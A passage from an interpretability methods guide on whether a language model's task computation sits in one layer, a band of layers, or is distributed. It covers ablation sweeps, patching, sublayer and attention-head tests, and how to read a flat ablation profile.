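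By these standards, layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B is a strong candidate for a single maths hub, but its status is still undetermined because Nepal and colleagues used only one kind of ablation and didn't patch the layer's output. Chameleon's layers 5 to 7 are a candidate for a band of layers. Confirming this would require a sweep that removes the layers themselves and a restoration that works better than random directions.

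Even a layer identified as the single hub may not compute the whole answer. Its contribution is necessary and carries the answer or something that determines it, but the layer could be relaying a result computed earlier. Ruling that out also requires comparing what the layer and all earlier layers write for problems with the same answer.

### After a flat profile

A flat profile should first raise doubts about the measurement. Multiple-choice scoring can miss damage that appears in generated text, so repeating the sweep with another score is worthwhile before looking for a more complicated explanation. If the profile stays flat, the next step is the tests below, listed from least to most demanding.

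1. *Sublayers.* Ablate attention and the MLP separately. This takes 64 ablations in a 32-layer model and can reveal two sublayers whose effects cancel when both are missing.
2. *Token positions.* If the sweep ablated only the last token, repeat it at the tokens that hold the relevant information, such as the numbers in an arithmetic problem. If it ablated every token, try the relevant ones alone, which disturbs the rest of the text less.
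3. *Joint ablation.* Remove blocks of neighbouring layers, then repeat the sweep with a suspected layer already missing, to expose layers that back each other up.
4. *Patching.* Copy one layer's output at a time from an intact run into a run with a changed prompt. A layer with an active backup can restore the answer here even though removing it does no harm.
5. *Heads.* Ablate or patch individual attention heads, starting in any layer that the other tests have singled out. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 of them, so some will stand out by chance and need checking on new prompts.

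A peak in one of these tests changes what the experimenter should test next, but doesn't settle where the task is computed. If two heads in layer 24 perform most of the computation but the rest of the layer masks their effect, the computation is localized to part of a layer, and the experimenter should hold those heads to the same standard of evidence as a single hub. If a joint ablation reveals two distant layers that can replace each other, it is clearer to report the pair, because neither "single hub" nor "band" describes them.

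If no layer stands out in any test, the conclusion depends on how small an effect the tests could have detected. Suppose removing the middle third of the layers raises the loss by 2 nats more on the task than on the control, and no single layer in that third can account for more than 0.1 nats. That would be fair evidence that the computation is distributed, provided the searches for backups also found none. If the error bars allowed a single layer to account for 1 nat, the same flat curve would not show whether the computation is distributed, and the next step would be to test more prompts.
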